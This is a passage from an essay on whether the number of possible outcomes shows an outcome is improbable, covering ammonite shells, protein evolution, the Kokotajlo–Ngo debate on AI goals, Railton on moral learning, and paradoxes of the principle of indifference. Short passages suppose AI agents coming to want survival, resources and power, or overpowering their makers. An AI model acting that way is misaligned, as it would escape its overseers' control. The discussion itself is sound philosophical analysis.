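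The ammonoids, extinct relatives of the squid, show how stable such a pattern can be. *Evolutionary tradeoffs, Pareto optimality and the morphology of ammonite shells* (Tendler, Mayo and Alon, 2015) compared 891 genera from three periods, each of which began after a mass extinction. It plotted how fast each shell expanded against the ratio of its inner to its outer radius. In every period the genera filled nearly the same triangle, because the lineages that survived each extinction evolved back into the shapes that had been lost. For any two periods, the area common to both triangles was between 71 and 84 per cent of the area they covered together.

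Tendler and his colleagues suggest that each corner of the triangle is the best shape for one task. One corner saves shell material, another reduces drag in the water and the third lets the animal grow quickly, while the shells in between are compromises. These tasks are conjectures, and other functions might also explain the corners. But the shapes in the empty regions can't all be impossible, because some animals, including the ammonoids' probable ancestors, grew shells whose turns don't overlap. One edge of the triangle lies near the curve where that overlap ends, and shells beyond the curve are weaker and less streamlined.

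*Optimal designs of mollusk shells from bivalves to snails* (Okabe and Yoshimura, 2017) explains much of the wider pattern by a single pressure to enclose as much space as possible with a given amount of shell. Earlier attempts failed because they assumed that a shell thickens in proportion to its size, which makes the most economical shape an impossibly tight coil. When Okabe and Yoshimura let thickness grow more slowly than size, the best shapes came to resemble real bivalves, ammonites and snails. So even someone who knew that evolution favoured economical shells would have predicted the wrong shapes without knowing how thickness changes as a shell grows.

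The claim that most of the space is empty also depends on how one draws the space. Gerber (2017), in *The geometry of morphospaces*, warns that the spread and spacing of species in Raup's diagram may not be meaningful. For example, expansion rates between 1 and 5 take up less than 1 per cent of an axis that runs from 1 to 500, but about 26 per cent if the axis is logarithmic. This objection undermines any exact figure for how much of the space species occupy, but not the finding that they cluster.

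### Proteins, legs and foxes

Creationists, who believe that God made living things in roughly their present form, use the large number of possible proteins to argue that life could not have evolved. As Gyges describes the usual argument in *Counting Arguments and AI*, they count the possible amino acid sequences in a protein, argue that only a tiny fraction do anything useful, often with a figure such as one in 10⁷⁷, and conclude that a useful one could never have arisen by chance.

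Mutations are random, but natural selection keeps the ones that help, so improvements accumulate. It is therefore a mistake to treat evolution as a single random draw. Useful proteins also tend to resemble other useful proteins. Gyges gives the example of the two proteins that let us see red and green, which are about 96 per cent alike. A green-sensitive protein is fairly easy to get by altering a red-sensitive one, though it would be very hard to get from scratch.

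A toy calculation shows the size of the error. A chain of 20 amino acids, with 20 options at each position, has 20²⁰ or about 10²⁶ versions, so finding a particular one by trying whole chains at random would take about that many attempts. Testing each position separately, and keeping it once it was right, would take about 20 attempts per position, or 400 in all. This works only if a partly correct chain is better than a wrong one. Evolution depends on a similar condition. As Gyges puts it, evolution can climb a smooth slope but can't jump up a cliff.

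In 2026 a critic of such reasoning about AI made a similar point about legs. Of all the possible genomes that would produce an animal at least as intelligent as a mouse, presumably only a minute fraction would produce one with legs, and most would produce blobs of brain or other thinking tissue. Yet legs are common among the intelligent animals that exist. The premise is a plausible guess, since nobody has counted the genomes. Legs are common partly because mice, crows and monkeys inherited their limbs from a common ancestor. Whether an animal has legs also depends on where it lives. Dolphins are intelligent, but their ancestors lost their hind legs after returning to the sea.

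Legs and working proteins show that an outcome can be probable even if it is rare among the possibilities. So do neural networks that perform well on new data, since far more possible networks fit only their training data. These examples don't show that good values are probable in AI. Selection favours working proteins because they help organisms survive and reproduce, and whether anything in the making of AI favours good values as strongly is a separate question. The critic who proposed the example of legs says we don't really know how hard it is to create a process that reliably produces AI that won't kill us.

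Gyges goes further and calls the argument that almost all possible AIs would kill everyone "logically the same argument" as the creationist one. But biologists could be sure the creationist calculation was wrong before anyone found the mistake, because working proteins exist. Nobody has seen a benevolent superintelligence, so even if the argument for doom fails, its conclusion could still be true.

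Animal breeding offers a more direct example of traits that change together. In 1959 the Soviet geneticist Dmitri Belyaev began breeding silver foxes in Siberia, choosing the parents of each generation for tameness alone. Over the following decades the foxes became friendly to people. Belyaev and his colleague Lyudmila Trut also reported floppy ears, curly tails and white patches that nobody had selected for. A tame fox with upright ears is possible, but if the same genes affect both behaviour and ears, a breeder who selects for one will tend to change the other.

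In 2020 Kathryn Lord and colleagues argued that the story was overstated. The Siberian foxes descended from animals on Canadian fur farms, where people had been breeding foxes since the nineteenth century, and traits such as white patches had appeared there before Belyaev started. Defenders of the experiment reply that the important finding is how much more common the traits became in the tame line. But traits can spread by chance in a small breeding population, so the foxes are doubtful evidence that tameness and floppy ears share a cause. Researchers have reported similar side effects in language models, where training on one narrow behaviour changed others, and those experiments are easier to repeat than the fox experiment.

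### A planet with Earth's map

Reasoning from the space of possibilities is sometimes sound. The AI forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo gives an example in the online discussion of *Distinguishing claims about training vs deployment*, an essay by the AI researcher Richard Ngo. We know almost nothing about the surface of the most distant Earth-sized planet in the Milky Way, but we can be very confident that a map of it would not look like a map of Earth. Kokotajlo says it is basically irrelevant that planets are not random draws from the space of possible maps, and that the one familiar example of an Earth-sized planet is Earth itself, because Earth's map is such a small region of that space.

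Kokotajlo thinks the debate about AI was in a similar position, though maybe a less extreme one, once Bostrom and Yudkowsky had got people to think about the space of possible minds and goals. He thinks the burden of proof should fall on whoever claims that AI will be fine by default. He would still welcome more rigorous work. It would be progress if geologists learned enough about drifting continents to estimate how probable each map was, but he would expect their estimates to confirm what people already had good reason to believe.

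He is right about the planet, and a rough calculation shows why. Divide a planet's surface into 1,000 squares and mark each one as land or sea. There are 2¹⁰⁰⁰ possible maps, or about 10³⁰¹. They are not equally probable, since land clumps into continents, so suppose that geology makes Earth's map a trillion trillion times more probable than the average map. The probability of a match is then 10²⁴ / 10³⁰¹, or 10⁻²⁷⁷. In general, if a target takes up a share *s* of the possibilities, and an outcome inside it is on average *k* times as probable as an outcome in the space as a whole, then

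P(target) = *k* × *s*.

A tiny *s* makes the target improbable unless *k* is large enough to compensate. For the planet, *s* is tiny and we know of nothing that could make *k* large enough, because no common cause links the details of the two surfaces. If somebody had sculpted the distant planet from a map of Earth, a match would be almost certain, however many other maps were possible. So this kind of reasoning works only if the target is very specific and there are good grounds for thinking that nothing strongly favours it.

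Ngo doubts that safe goals are such a specific target, because people understand the range of possible goals far too poorly to conclude that all but a tiny part of it leads to disaster. He thinks Kokotajlo argues in a circle, by assuming that goals are unbounded by default, so that an agent always wants more of something, and then concluding that bounded goals are hard to get. Ngo offers himself as a counterexample, since he is a general intelligence and can want to put a strawberry on a plate and then do nothing else, without causing a catastrophe.

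Kokotajlo answers that Ngo may be harmless only because he shares other people's values. Kokotajlo imagines Ngo waking up in the body of a giant robot, built by foolish aliens who want him to put a berry on a plate. If Ngo saw an easy way to overpower the aliens and rescue his comrades on Earth, he would not bother with the berry. But the imagined Ngo cares about much more than berries, so the example shows what an agent with larger aims would do. It doesn't show how rare bounded aims are. Kokotajlo denies that he is assuming unbounded goals, but he ends the exchange by admitting "a good chance" that he is wrong and Ngo is right.

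Ngo also questions whether the second condition holds, using an example from the researcher Ben Garfinkel. Almost all possible ways of putting a car together leave out the steering wheel, but this tells us very little about the cars people build, because builders deliberately choose from a small set of designs. The comparison works for anything engineers know how to install and inspect, but it is less reassuring about values, which may be much harder to install or inspect. Kokotajlo objects that one could just as well compare AI to an invasive species, or to the side effects of earlier technologies. He says nobody doubts that a paperclip-making AI would make paperclips, and the worry is about what else it would do.

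Kokotajlo has another analogy, for people who know nothing about how AI will work. Someone is about to roll a strangely carved, loaded die in a game. You think one symbol brings disaster, and then you learn that every symbol but one does. You should now expect disaster, even though the die is loaded. That seems right if you have no idea which way the die is loaded, but anyone who can find out should do so. The analogy also depends on nearly all goals being bad, which Ngo disputes. The two disagree less than their examples suggest. Ngo agrees that the classic arguments gave people a reason to worry more about AI, and Kokotajlo gives even odds that people changed their minds too much.

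### Intelligence and good values

Intelligent systems might tend towards good values in particular. The philosopher Peter Railton argues that learning to be moral and learning in general may be too entangled to separate. His *Ethical Learning, Natural and Artificial* (2020) concerns a reliable capacity to detect ethically relevant features of a situation and respond to them appropriately. If engineers could add this capacity to a finished general intelligence, someone could also remove it and leave the intelligence intact. But if the two develop from a common source, removing one would seriously damage the other.

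Railton's main evidence comes from children. An infant has to begin by trusting her eyes, her memory and the people around her, and correct her mistakes later. If she waited for proof that her eyes and memory were reliable, she would never learn anything, because she needs them to collect that proof. To predict what people will do, she must learn to represent what they want and believe, which moral judgement also requires. In their second year, infants try to help a stranger who is failing at a task, without encouragement or reward. At three or four, children object to rules from people in authority if they think the rules are harmful or unfair.

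Railton also compares children with chimpanzees. At the age of two, both are said to be about equally good at solving problems alone, but children readily join others in a shared task and divide the rewards. He attributes much of the later growth of human intelligence to this kind of cooperation. He adds that psychopaths tend to have serious deficits in attention, impulse control and foreseeing bad outcomes, even for themselves, although popular culture presents them as supremely rational.

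Successful manipulators are an awkward case. Railton grants that people with "Machiavellian" personalities can be quite intelligent and prosper for a long time by exploiting others. He replies that exploiting a community of inquirers is different from building one, and he takes building one to be closer to the aim of AI research. For example, self-driving cars would learn faster if they shared their data than if each kept its own for advantage. That is a good reason for the cars to cooperate with one another, but they could share all their data without caring about pedestrians.

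It is also unclear how far the evidence from children applies to machines. Human infants are helpless and learn a great deal through the people who look after them, while an AI can learn from a library of text that its developers give it, without having to earn anyone's trust. Railton believes the benefits of trust and cooperation depend on very general facts about agents in groups, not on human biology. That may be true for a machine that needs partners, but one powerful enough to do without them would have less reason to cooperate.

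As Dung reads Railton, systems that develop superintelligence would acquire moral abilities by default, so a superintelligence without them would be unlikely. Dung notes that Railton does not claim that every possible way of building a superintelligence would make it moral. He therefore grants that the orthogonality thesis could, strictly speaking, still be true if Railton is right, but he accepts that Railton's view conflicts with the spirit of the thesis and would undermine the argument for existential risk.

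Dung's reply to Railton again relies on the difference between understanding morality and caring about it. This is a fair objection to part of the evidence, since a child's growing ability to read other minds is mainly an ability to notice things, which a manipulator also needs. But the capacity Railton describes includes responding appropriately, and his examples of spontaneous helping concern what children are motivated to do. Dung's reply also starts from a finished agent that wants only paperclips and has no reason to change, whereas Railton is asking how a learning system acquires its aims. Dung says a successful objection to the thesis must show that learning certain abilities requires certain final goals, and he thinks Railton doesn't attempt this. Railton's claim that learners need a cooperative disposition comes close to doing so, at least for beings that learn mainly from others.

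For systems that people build, the issue is whether a developer can change the goals without disturbing the intelligence. Ngo, building on an idea of Garfinkel's, calls the view that this is possible the "process orthogonality thesis" and argues that it has to be judged separately for each method of building AI. It holds for a simple game-playing program that searches through possible moves, because reversing the scores for winning and losing produces a program that is very good at losing. It is less plausible for a system that learns by training, because a task that is too simple will never make the system intelligent, and the training data affect both its abilities and its goals. The thesis might be mostly true if developers first train a model on a large body of text and then train it towards particular goals.

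Ngo warns that entanglement may not be good news, because the goals that come most easily with intelligence might be dangerous. He predicts that agents trained on hard enough tasks in rich enough environments will come to want survival, resources and power for their own sake, because agents that want those things will do better in training.

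## When may possibilities be treated as equally probable?

In the example of the distant planet, a target's probability was its share of the possibilities, *s*, multiplied by *k*, a factor for how strongly anything favours it. Someone who knows of nothing that favours one possibility over another may want to set *k* to 1, so that the target's probability equals its share. This step relies on the principle of indifference, the rule that possibilities get equal probability when we have no reason to choose between them. Anyone who infers that a kind of AI goal is likely from the number of possible goals of that kind needs some version of this principle. People disputed it long before AI, and the standard examples involve dice, cubes and straws.

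In 1814 the French mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace defined an event's probability as the number of cases in which it happens divided by the number of all "equally possible" cases, meaning cases about which we are equally uncertain. John Maynard Keynes, who criticized the principle behind this definition, named it the principle of indifference in 1921. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Interpretations of Probability* (2002) describes an old objection to Laplace's wording. Possibility doesn't come in degrees, so "equally possible" seems to mean "equally probable", which makes the definition circular. Keynes's version refers to reasons instead, but it may also be circular when someone has evidence on both sides and must judge that it balances.

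The principle seems right for dice. A person with no reason to expect one face of a die more than another gives each of the six a probability of 1/6. The die's physical symmetry also supports that number, because the faces are alike and tumbling affects them alike. Norton (2008), in *Ignorance and Indifference*, considers this symmetry the more reliable guide in such cases. Course notes at the University of Pittsburgh explain the principle as a generalisation from such cases that keeps the phrase "no reason to favor" but drops the mechanism that justified equal probabilities.

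Suppose a cheat has loaded the die and you don't know which face he favours. The chance of a six is no longer 1/6, but 1/6 still seems the right credence for the first throw. So the principle is at best a rule for credences, and it doesn't imply that the outcomes will occur equally often.

### One set of possibilities, several answers

Keynes imagined a man who comes from France, Ireland or Great Britain. If we know nothing else and treat the three countries as equally probable, the probability that he comes from France is 1/3. But if we divide the possibilities into France and the British Isles, it is 1/2. Some ways of dividing the possibilities are plainly artificial. For example, the sensible probability that a stranger's playing card is the four of clubs is 1/52. Nobody calculates it as 1/3 × 1/2 = 1/6 on the grounds that the card is a three, a four or something else, and that a four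 is either a club or not. In other cases, several divisions look equally natural.

The most famous of these is a problem that Joseph Bertrand published in 1889. An equilateral triangle sits inside a circle with its corners on the circumference, and someone draws a chord, a straight line from edge to edge of the circle, at random. Bertrand asked for the probability that the chord is longer than a side of the triangle, and there are at least three answers.

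- **1/3.** Start the chord at a corner of the triangle, as Norton does in *Bertrand's Geometrical Paradoxes*. The possible directions cover 180 degrees, which the two sides of the triangle that meet there divide into three angles of 60 degrees. The chord is longer than a side only if it lies in the middle angle. If all directions are equally probable, the answer is 1/3.
- **1/2.** Fix the chord's direction and ask how far it passes from the centre. Each side of the triangle lies exactly half a radius from the centre, so the chord is longer than a side if it passes closer than that. If all distances from zero to one radius are equally probable, the answer is 1/2.
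- **1/4.** Ask where the chord's midpoint falls. The chord is longer than a side if the midpoint lies within half a radius of the centre, in a smaller circle with (1/2)² = 1/4 of the area. If equal areas are equally probable, the answer is 1/4.

The philosopher Bas van Fraassen gave a simpler example in 1989. Suppose we know only that a factory makes cubes with sides of up to one foot. What is the probability that the next cube has a side of at most half a foot? If all lengths are equally probable, it is 1/2. But a cube with a side of half a foot has a volume of (1/2)³ = 1/8 of a cubic foot, so if all volumes up to one cubic foot are equally probable, the answer is 1/8. If all face areas are equally probable, it is 1/4. In general, if we spread probability evenly over the *n*th power of the side, the answer is (1/2)ⁿ, which can take any value between 0 and 1 depending on which positive number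 we choose for *n*.

Each answer is right for a different kind of machine. A machine that sets the side length by turning a dial at random would make half its cubes small, while one that melts a random amount of metal for each cube would make an eighth of them small. We can't tell from the description which machine the factory uses. So "half of the possibilities" has no definite meaning here until someone chooses a measure, which is a rule that assigns sizes to sets of possibilities.

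### Can a person who starts out indifferent learn?

These contradictions can arise without continuous quantities such as length, since Keynes's example involved only three countries. Even with a finite list, the choice of which possibilities to treat as equally probable can determine whether a person learns anything from experience. Rudolf Carnap, who tried in the mid-twentieth century to found probability on logic, studied simple worlds in which each object either has a property or lacks it. A world of two balls, each either red or not, has four complete descriptions. If the labels on the balls don't matter, there are only three structures: two red balls, one or none. We can give equal probability to the descriptions or to the structures. In the second case, each structure gets 1/3, so the two descriptions with one red ball get 1/6 each.

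| Description | Equal weight for each description | Equal weight for each structure |
|---|---|---|
| Both balls are red | 1/4 | 1/3 |
| Only the first is red | 1/4 | 1/6 |
| Only the second is red | 1/4 | 1/6 |
| Neither is red | 1/4 | 1/3 |

Both columns make the probability that the second ball is red 1/2. Now suppose we look at the first ball and it is red. With equal weight for each description, the probability that the second is red too is

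(1/4) / (1/4 + 1/4) = 1/2,

so the first ball has taught us nothing about the second. With equal weight for each structure, it is

(1/3) / (1/3 + 1/6) = 2/3.

The difference grows with the number of balls. After 98 red balls in a row, someone who weighted all descriptions equally at the start still puts the probability that the next ball is red at 1/2, while someone who weighted all structures equally puts it at 99/100. The second figure follows from a formula that Laplace had already proposed, which gives the probability of another success after *n* successes in a row as (*n* + 1)/(*n* + 2).

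Carnap preferred the second measure, because it allows learning and seemed to him simple and natural. But infinitely many other measures also allow learning. He later described a whole family of them with a number λ that sets how slowly a person learns. For two possible colours, after *s* balls of which *r* were red, the probability that the next is red is

(*r* + λ/2) / (*s* + λ).

Setting λ to 2 gives Laplace's formula. If λ is 2,000, then 98 red balls in a row raise the probability that the next ball is red from 50 per cent to only about 52 per cent. There seems to be no logical reason to choose one value of λ over another.

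Physicists face a similar choice when they count how two particles can occupy two states. If we treat the particles as distinct, there are four arrangements (first column of the table). Photons follow Bose–Einstein statistics, under which there are three arrangements, each with a probability of 1/3 (second column). Two electrons can never share a state, so they have only one arrangement. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the four-way count applies to no known particles, and nobody could have discovered any of this by reflection alone.

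### Symmetries of the problem

The physicist Edwin Jaynes believed that Bertrand's problem has a single correct answer. Jaynes (1973), in *The Well-Posed Problem*, imagines someone tossing long straws onto a circle drawn on the floor. Bertrand didn't specify the circle's size or its exact position. Jaynes reasons that if the question has a definite answer, that answer can't depend on the size or position, so a small change in either must leave the probabilities the same.

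Only the answer 1/2 meets this requirement. The answer 1/3 assumes that the points where the straws cross the circle are spread evenly around its edge. If that is true of one circle, it won't be true of a smaller circle inside it, so this answer fails the test of size. The answer 1/4 passes that test but fails when someone moves the circle, because straws that form chords with evenly spread midpoints in one circle don't do so in a neighbouring one. Jaynes and a colleague, Charles Tyler, then threw broom straws from a standing position at a circle five inches across. The chord lengths from 128 successful tosses closely matched the prediction.

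Jaynes's result is impressive, but it concerns a particular way of drawing chords. He points out that a precise enough machine could toss straws to give any distribution of lengths on a given circle. So his prediction depends on a fact about the throwers, that they are too clumsy to treat one circle differently from another. R-bloggers' *failures and uses of Jaynes' principle of transformation groups* (2015) quotes an objection by Alon Drory, who shows that the same symmetries of rotation, size and position give all three classical answers, depending on which procedure for choosing a chord they are applied to.

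A requirement of symmetry can also be too strong to satisfy. Norton uses an example from Richard von Mises, in which a glass holds a mixture of wine and water, and the ratio of water to wine is between 1/2 and 2. If we are indifferent over the values of that ratio, and so spread probability evenly across them, the probability that there is more wine than water is 1/3. The ratio of wine to water is also between 1/2 and 2, and if we spread probability evenly across its values instead, the probability is 2/3. Swapping "wine" and "water" leaves the problem the same, so we have no reason to prefer either ratio. A distribution that is unchanged by the swap must give 1/2, which neither even spread does.

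With less information, the symmetries contradict one another. Suppose we know only that some quantity *x* lies between 0 and 1. We could describe it equally well by *y* = 1 − *x*, or by *z* = 1 − √(2*x* − *x*²). Each of these also runs from 0 to 1, and applying either formula twice brings back *x*, so the old and new descriptions are symmetrical. If our probabilities must stay the same when we replace *x* with *y*, then *x* is as likely to be below 0.5 as above 0.5. If they must stay the same when we replace *x* with *z*, then *x* is as likely to be below 0.5 as above 0.134. Both can be true only if *x* has no probability of lying between 0.134 and 0.5. Repeating the argument from other starting points leaves no probability anywhere in the range.

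Jaynes noticed this danger. In 1973 he wrote that nobody seemed to know how to judge whether a problem was well posed, and he called this a major weakness of statistical practice. Norton remarks that this admission is missing from Jaynes's last book, where he dismisses complete ignorance as too vague to analyse.

Jaynes also championed the principle of maximum entropy, under which a person chooses the least informative distribution that her evidence allows. For a finite list of possibilities with no further evidence, this gives equal probabilities. Shackel and Rowbottom (2020), in *Bertrand's paradox and the maximum entropy principle*, find that it handles the chords no better than indifference does. Another response is that Bertrand treated several different questions as one, and each has its own answer. Shackel (2007), in *Bertrand's Paradox and the principle of indifference*, argues that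 neither separating the questions nor adding conditions to single one out has resolved the paradox. Separating them seems reasonable for a mathematician, but it doesn't help someone who has to bet on the next cube and can't ask how the factory works.

### Causes before effects

Huemer (2009), in *Explanationist Aid for the Theory of Inductive Logic*, suggests that we should assign equal probability to the possibilities that explain the others. In one of his examples, someone draws a marble that may be red, blue or green, then turns a lamp on if the marble is red and off otherwise. Nearly everyone will say that the probability that the lamp is on is 1/3, because one colour in three turns it on, rather than 1/2, because it is either on or off. Huemer's explanation is that the marble determines the state of the lamp, and not the other way round.

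Huemer applies the same rule to a driver, Sue, who took between one and two hours to travel 100 miles. If we treat all times in that range as equally probable, the probability that she took less than an hour and a half is 1/2. Her speed was between 50 and 100 miles an hour, and she took less than an hour and a half if it was above 66.7, so treating all speeds as equally probable gives 2/3. Huemer chooses 2/3 because speed determines how long a given distance takes. But a driver with an appointment may choose her speed to suit the time she has, and then the time explains the speed. We would therefore have to know something about Sue to apply the rule.

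Huemer's aim is to justify learning from experience. If a process has a fixed chance of giving a certain outcome, that chance helps to explain the outcomes, so we should treat its possible values as equally probable. Averaging over them gives Laplace's formula. This reasoning depends on the view that laws of nature govern events. On the rival view, associated with David Hume, laws only summarise what happens, so the events explain the laws. We should then treat all possible sequences of events as equally probable, which prevents learning, as it did with the balls. Huemer counts this as a reason to reject Hume's view.

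Spreading probability evenly over the possible chances of success gives zero probability to a chance of exactly 1, so no number of successes could confirm a law without exceptions. To avoid this, Huemer considers giving half the probability to the hypothesis that the outcome is fully determined. A single success would then raise the probability of another to 5/6, which he calls "scarcely believable". He suggests further adjustments, but each requires another decision about how to divide the possibilities.

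Smithson presses this point in *The Principle of Indifference and Inductive Skepticism* with two hypotheses. One is that the chance of success is fixed for all time, and the other is that it is fixed until today and zero from then on. Past successes fit both equally well. If the two start out equally probable and together have nearly all the probability, then even after 98 successes the probability of another is only about ½ × 99/100, or just under 50 per cent. Smithson also doubts that Huemer's rule settles the case of the cube factory. The rule works best where we already know what causes what, as with the lamp.

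### Shorter descriptions

Most people would dismiss the hypothesis that the chance drops to zero today because it is needlessly complicated. Schwarz, in *Simplicity and indifference*, considers simplicity as a remedy for the way in which naive indifference prevents learning. A mathematical version, which Ray Solomonoff developed in the 1960s, gives each hypothesis a weight according to the length of its shortest description. If the description takes *L* binary digits, the weight is

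2⁻ᴸ.

Each extra binary digit halves the weight, so a hypothesis that takes 30 digits to describe starts out about a million (2²⁰) times less probable than one that takes 10. If no description is the beginning of another, the weights add up to no more than 1, even for an endless list of hypotheses.

This abandons indifference between hypotheses and makes the result depend on a language. The philosopher Nelson Goodman invented the word "grue" to show how much the choice of language can matter. In a simplified version, something is grue if it is green before 2050 and blue from then on, and bleen if it is blue before 2050 and green from then on. In English, "emeralds are always green" is shorter than "emeralds are green before 2050 and blue from then on". But people whose basic words are "grue" and "bleen" would state the second hypothesis as "emeralds are always grue" and the first as "emeralds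 are grue before 2050 and bleen from then on". They would therefore find the first more complicated and start out thinking it less likely.

If both languages can express every computation, their disagreement is provably limited, because a program of some fixed length can translate from one to the other and no description needs to grow by more than that length. With a translator of 100 binary digits, the weights may differ by a factor of up to 2¹⁰⁰, or about 10³⁰. A hundred independent observations would cancel that factor if each were twice as likely on the hypothesis with the lower weight. The choice of language matters less as evidence accumulates, but only if the evidence distinguishes the hypotheses, and no observation made before 2050 distinguishes green emeralds from grue ones.

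### Two defences of the principle itself

Roger White argued in 2010 that critics had blamed the wrong premise. Suppose the factory's cubes have sides of up to 2 centimetres, and therefore volumes of up to 8 cubic centimetres. We seem to have as much reason to expect a side below 1 as a side above 1. We also seem to have as much reason to expect a volume between 0 and 1 as a volume between 1 and 2. But a side below 1 means a volume below 1, and a side above 1 means a volume between 1 and 8. So we would have as much reason to expect a volume between 1 and 2 as a volume between 1 and 8, which is absurd because the second range includes the first and much more besides. The argument reaches this absurdity without using probabilities, so White concludes that we were wrong about where our evidence is balanced, and that the principle is not at fault.

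White's argument treats "no more reason for either" like equality, so that if A is level with B, and B with C, then A is level with C. This is open to doubt. A historian might have no more reason to believe that a lost letter was a love letter than that a certain medieval harvest failed, and no more reason to believe the reverse. If she then found slight evidence that the harvest failed, she might still be unable to rank the two. In that case her reasons were not equal to begin with, because the new evidence would then have given her more reason to believe that the harvest failed. Christopher Meacham argues in *Impermissive Bayesianism* that White's defence doesn't succeed. Even if it does, it shows only that at least one of our judgements about the cubes is mistaken, not which one, so it doesn't supply a probability for the next cube.

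Pettigrew, in *Accuracy, Risk, and the Principle of Indifference*, defends equal credences because they protect a person from serious error. Suppose a prize is behind one of three doors. We can score someone's credences by adding up their squared distances from 1 for the right door and from 0 for the others, so a lower score is more accurate. Credences of 1/3 each score (2/3)² + (1/3)² + (1/3)² ≈ 0.67 wherever the prize is. Credences of 1/2, 1/4 and 1/4 score 0.375 if the prize is behind the favoured door, but 0.875 if it isn't. Any uneven credences have a worst case above 0.67, so someone who cares only about making their worst possible score as low as possible will choose equal ones.

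It isn't obvious that a rational person should be so cautious, when a slightly bolder guess may score much better. Myrvold (2017), in *Learning is a Risky Business*, also objects that such indifference rules out learning from experience. In the table of balls, equal credences over all the descriptions are the safest by Pettigrew's standard, but they leave a person's credence in red at 1/2, however many red balls are drawn. Pettigrew (2022), in *Epistemic Risk and the Demands of Rationality*, accepts much of this. He now thinks that reason permits equal credences, despite their consequences for learning, but doesn't require them.

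### Ignorance without a single number

Norton regards the principle of indifference as close to a platitude and blames the paradoxes on a further assumption, that complete ignorance must be represented by a probability distribution. Probabilities add, so if three countries are equally probable, two of them together must be twice as probable as the third. But a person who knows nothing about the man's nationality may be just as ignorant about "Ireland or Great Britain" as about "France".

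Norton supports this with a story about a code book. You expect a coded message and have no idea whether its plain text, "sea", is true. Then you learn that you had the wrong book and that the code you took to mean "sea" means "not sea". If your ignorance is complete, this shouldn't change your attitude to the message. He concludes that under complete ignorance, every claim that is neither a logical truth nor a contradiction gets the same degree of belief. "The side is at most half a foot" and "the volume is at most half a cubic foot" both get that degree, and no paradox follows because the degrees don't add.

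Such a state, however, has little practical use. Norton grants that it can't be updated in the usual Bayesian way, and it can't be used to decide how to bet. He does think it applies to reasoning about certain physical systems whose laws leave their future open. For most purposes, it seems better for describing where inquiry starts than for reasoning.

Other philosophers keep probabilities but represent a person's opinion with a set of probability functions instead of one. Her credence is then imprecise, and she believes only what all the functions agree on. For the cube factory, she might include one function that is uniform over length, one over area and one over volume, and say that the probability of a small cube lies between 1/8 and 1/2. That seems more honest than choosing one answer, but nothing in the problem justifies stopping at volume. Once she includes every power of the side,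 the range runs from 0 to 1.

If she treats all the apparent symmetries of the 2-centimetre cubes alike, no narrower range is consistent. Let *a* be the lowest probability that the set gives to each of the eight equal ranges of volume. The seven ranges from 1 to 8 cubic centimetres must then have a total probability of at least 7*a*. A cube falls in one of those seven ranges if its side is above 1 centimetre, and in the first range if its side is below 1 centimetre. By symmetry, these two cases must have the same lowest probability, which is *a*. So *a* must be at least 7*a*, which is possible only if *a* is zero. The lower limit is therefore 0, and the upper limit must be 1.

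A credence that covers the whole range is hard to change. A set that contains every possible opinion about a coin includes some that initially gave tails such a high probability that even a hundred heads in a row barely change them, so the range for the next toss stays as wide as before. Leaving out the extreme opinions makes learning possible, but then someone has to decide which opinions are extreme. Norton also objects that complete ignorance should look the same when we swap every claim with its negation, and a set of ordinary probability functions doesn't.

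White's objection to imprecise credences uses a coin that you know to be fair. Suppose you have no idea whether some claim is true, so your credence in it covers the whole range from 0 to 1. A friend who knows the answer writes "true" on one side of the coin and "false" on the other, with the correct word on the heads side, and paints over the coin to hide which side is heads. The coin lands with "true" facing up. You now know that it landed heads if and only if the claim is true, so your credence in heads must match your credence in the claim. Seeing the word doesn't seem to tell you anything about the claim, so your credence in heads apparently has to spread from 1/2 to the whole range. White finds this absurd. Defenders of imprecise credences can reply that you did learn that the result of the toss now depends on a matter about which you know nothing.

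### Ranges without end

All these examples have a finite list or a limited range. The outcomes on an endless list can't all be equally probable. Suppose every whole number had the same probability of winning a lottery. If that probability were above zero, the total for enough numbers would exceed 1, as it would for enough equally probable rival value systems. If it were zero, the total would be zero instead of 1. A range without an upper limit has the same problem, because we can divide it into an endless list of stretches of equal length. Mathematicians say that an even spread over such a range can't be normalised, meaning that no scaling makes its total equal 1.

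The second half of this proof assumes that probabilities add up over endless lists as well as finite ones. The Italian mathematician Bruno de Finetti rejected that assumption. Without it, each number can have probability zero while "some number wins" has probability 1. But suppose Ann and Bob each draw a number in such a lottery. If you look at Ann's first, you will become certain that Bob's is higher, because only finitely many numbers are lower than or equal to hers. If you look at Bob's first, you will become certain that Ann's is higher. Because you know this before looking at either number, it is hard to trust the certainty that follows.

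The debate over fine-tuning contains the fullest discussion of this problem, and is probably the closest parallel to inferring the probability of an AI's goals from the range of possible goals. Many physicists believe that life could not have arisen if some physical constants, such as the strengths of the basic forces, had been slightly different. Defenders of the fine-tuning argument infer that a universe with life was very unlikely to arise by chance, and often conclude that somebody designed it.

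In *Probabilities and the Fine‐Tuning Argument*, McGrew, McGrew and Vestrup (2001) question whether the values of a physical constant that permit life are improbable because they fall in a narrow range. A range is narrow only in comparison with a larger one. If the larger range includes every value the constant could logically have had, it has no end, and an even spread over it is not a probability distribution. On their view, the narrowness of the range that permits life therefore doesn't yield a probability at all.

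They add a reductio. Suppose life required a constant to lie between 1.000 and 1.001. That interval is vanishingly small compared with an endless range, but so is the interval from 0.001 to 10,000,000. If the argument works for the first interval, it should work equally well for the second, and a universe in which life could survive almost any change to the constant would be just as strong evidence of design. Physicists' discoveries about how delicately the constants are balanced would make no difference to the argument.

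Some defenders accept this conclusion and say that "coarse-tuning" is a good argument too. They can follow de Finetti and assign every finite interval a probability of zero. This is consistent, but it makes the width of the interval irrelevant, and the original argument was persuasive because the interval was narrow.

Robin Collins proposed instead that we consider only the values of the constants for which physicists can work out whether life would be possible, and ask what share of those values permit it. That share is a definite number, but it depends on what physicists can calculate. If better methods doubled the range they could study, and none of the new values permitted life, the probability of life would halve, even though nobody had learned anything about how the constants got their values.

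Defenders also point out that the problem isn't limited to arguments about design. Scientists testing a theory with an adjustable constant need a probability distribution over its values, and they use one that isn't uniform over an infinite range. This is a good reply to the objection that an infinite range makes probability impossible, but it means that the distribution must be based on something other than the range. Colyvan, Garfield and Priest argue in *Problems with the Argument from Fine Tuning* that even if the universe is finely tuned, it doesn't follow that it is improbable.

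An uneven distribution restores the difference in probability between the two intervals. Suppose the probability of a constant's value falls off exponentially from zero, with an average of 1. The interval from 1.000 to 1.001 then has a probability of about 1 in 2,700, while the interval from 0.001 to 10,000,000 has a probability of about 0.999. If the average is 1,000, the narrow interval's probability falls to about 1 in a million and the wide interval's remains close to 1. If the average is a trillion, even the wide interval has a probability of only about 1 in 100,000. All three distributions allow every positive value, so knowing which values are possible doesn't help us choose among them.

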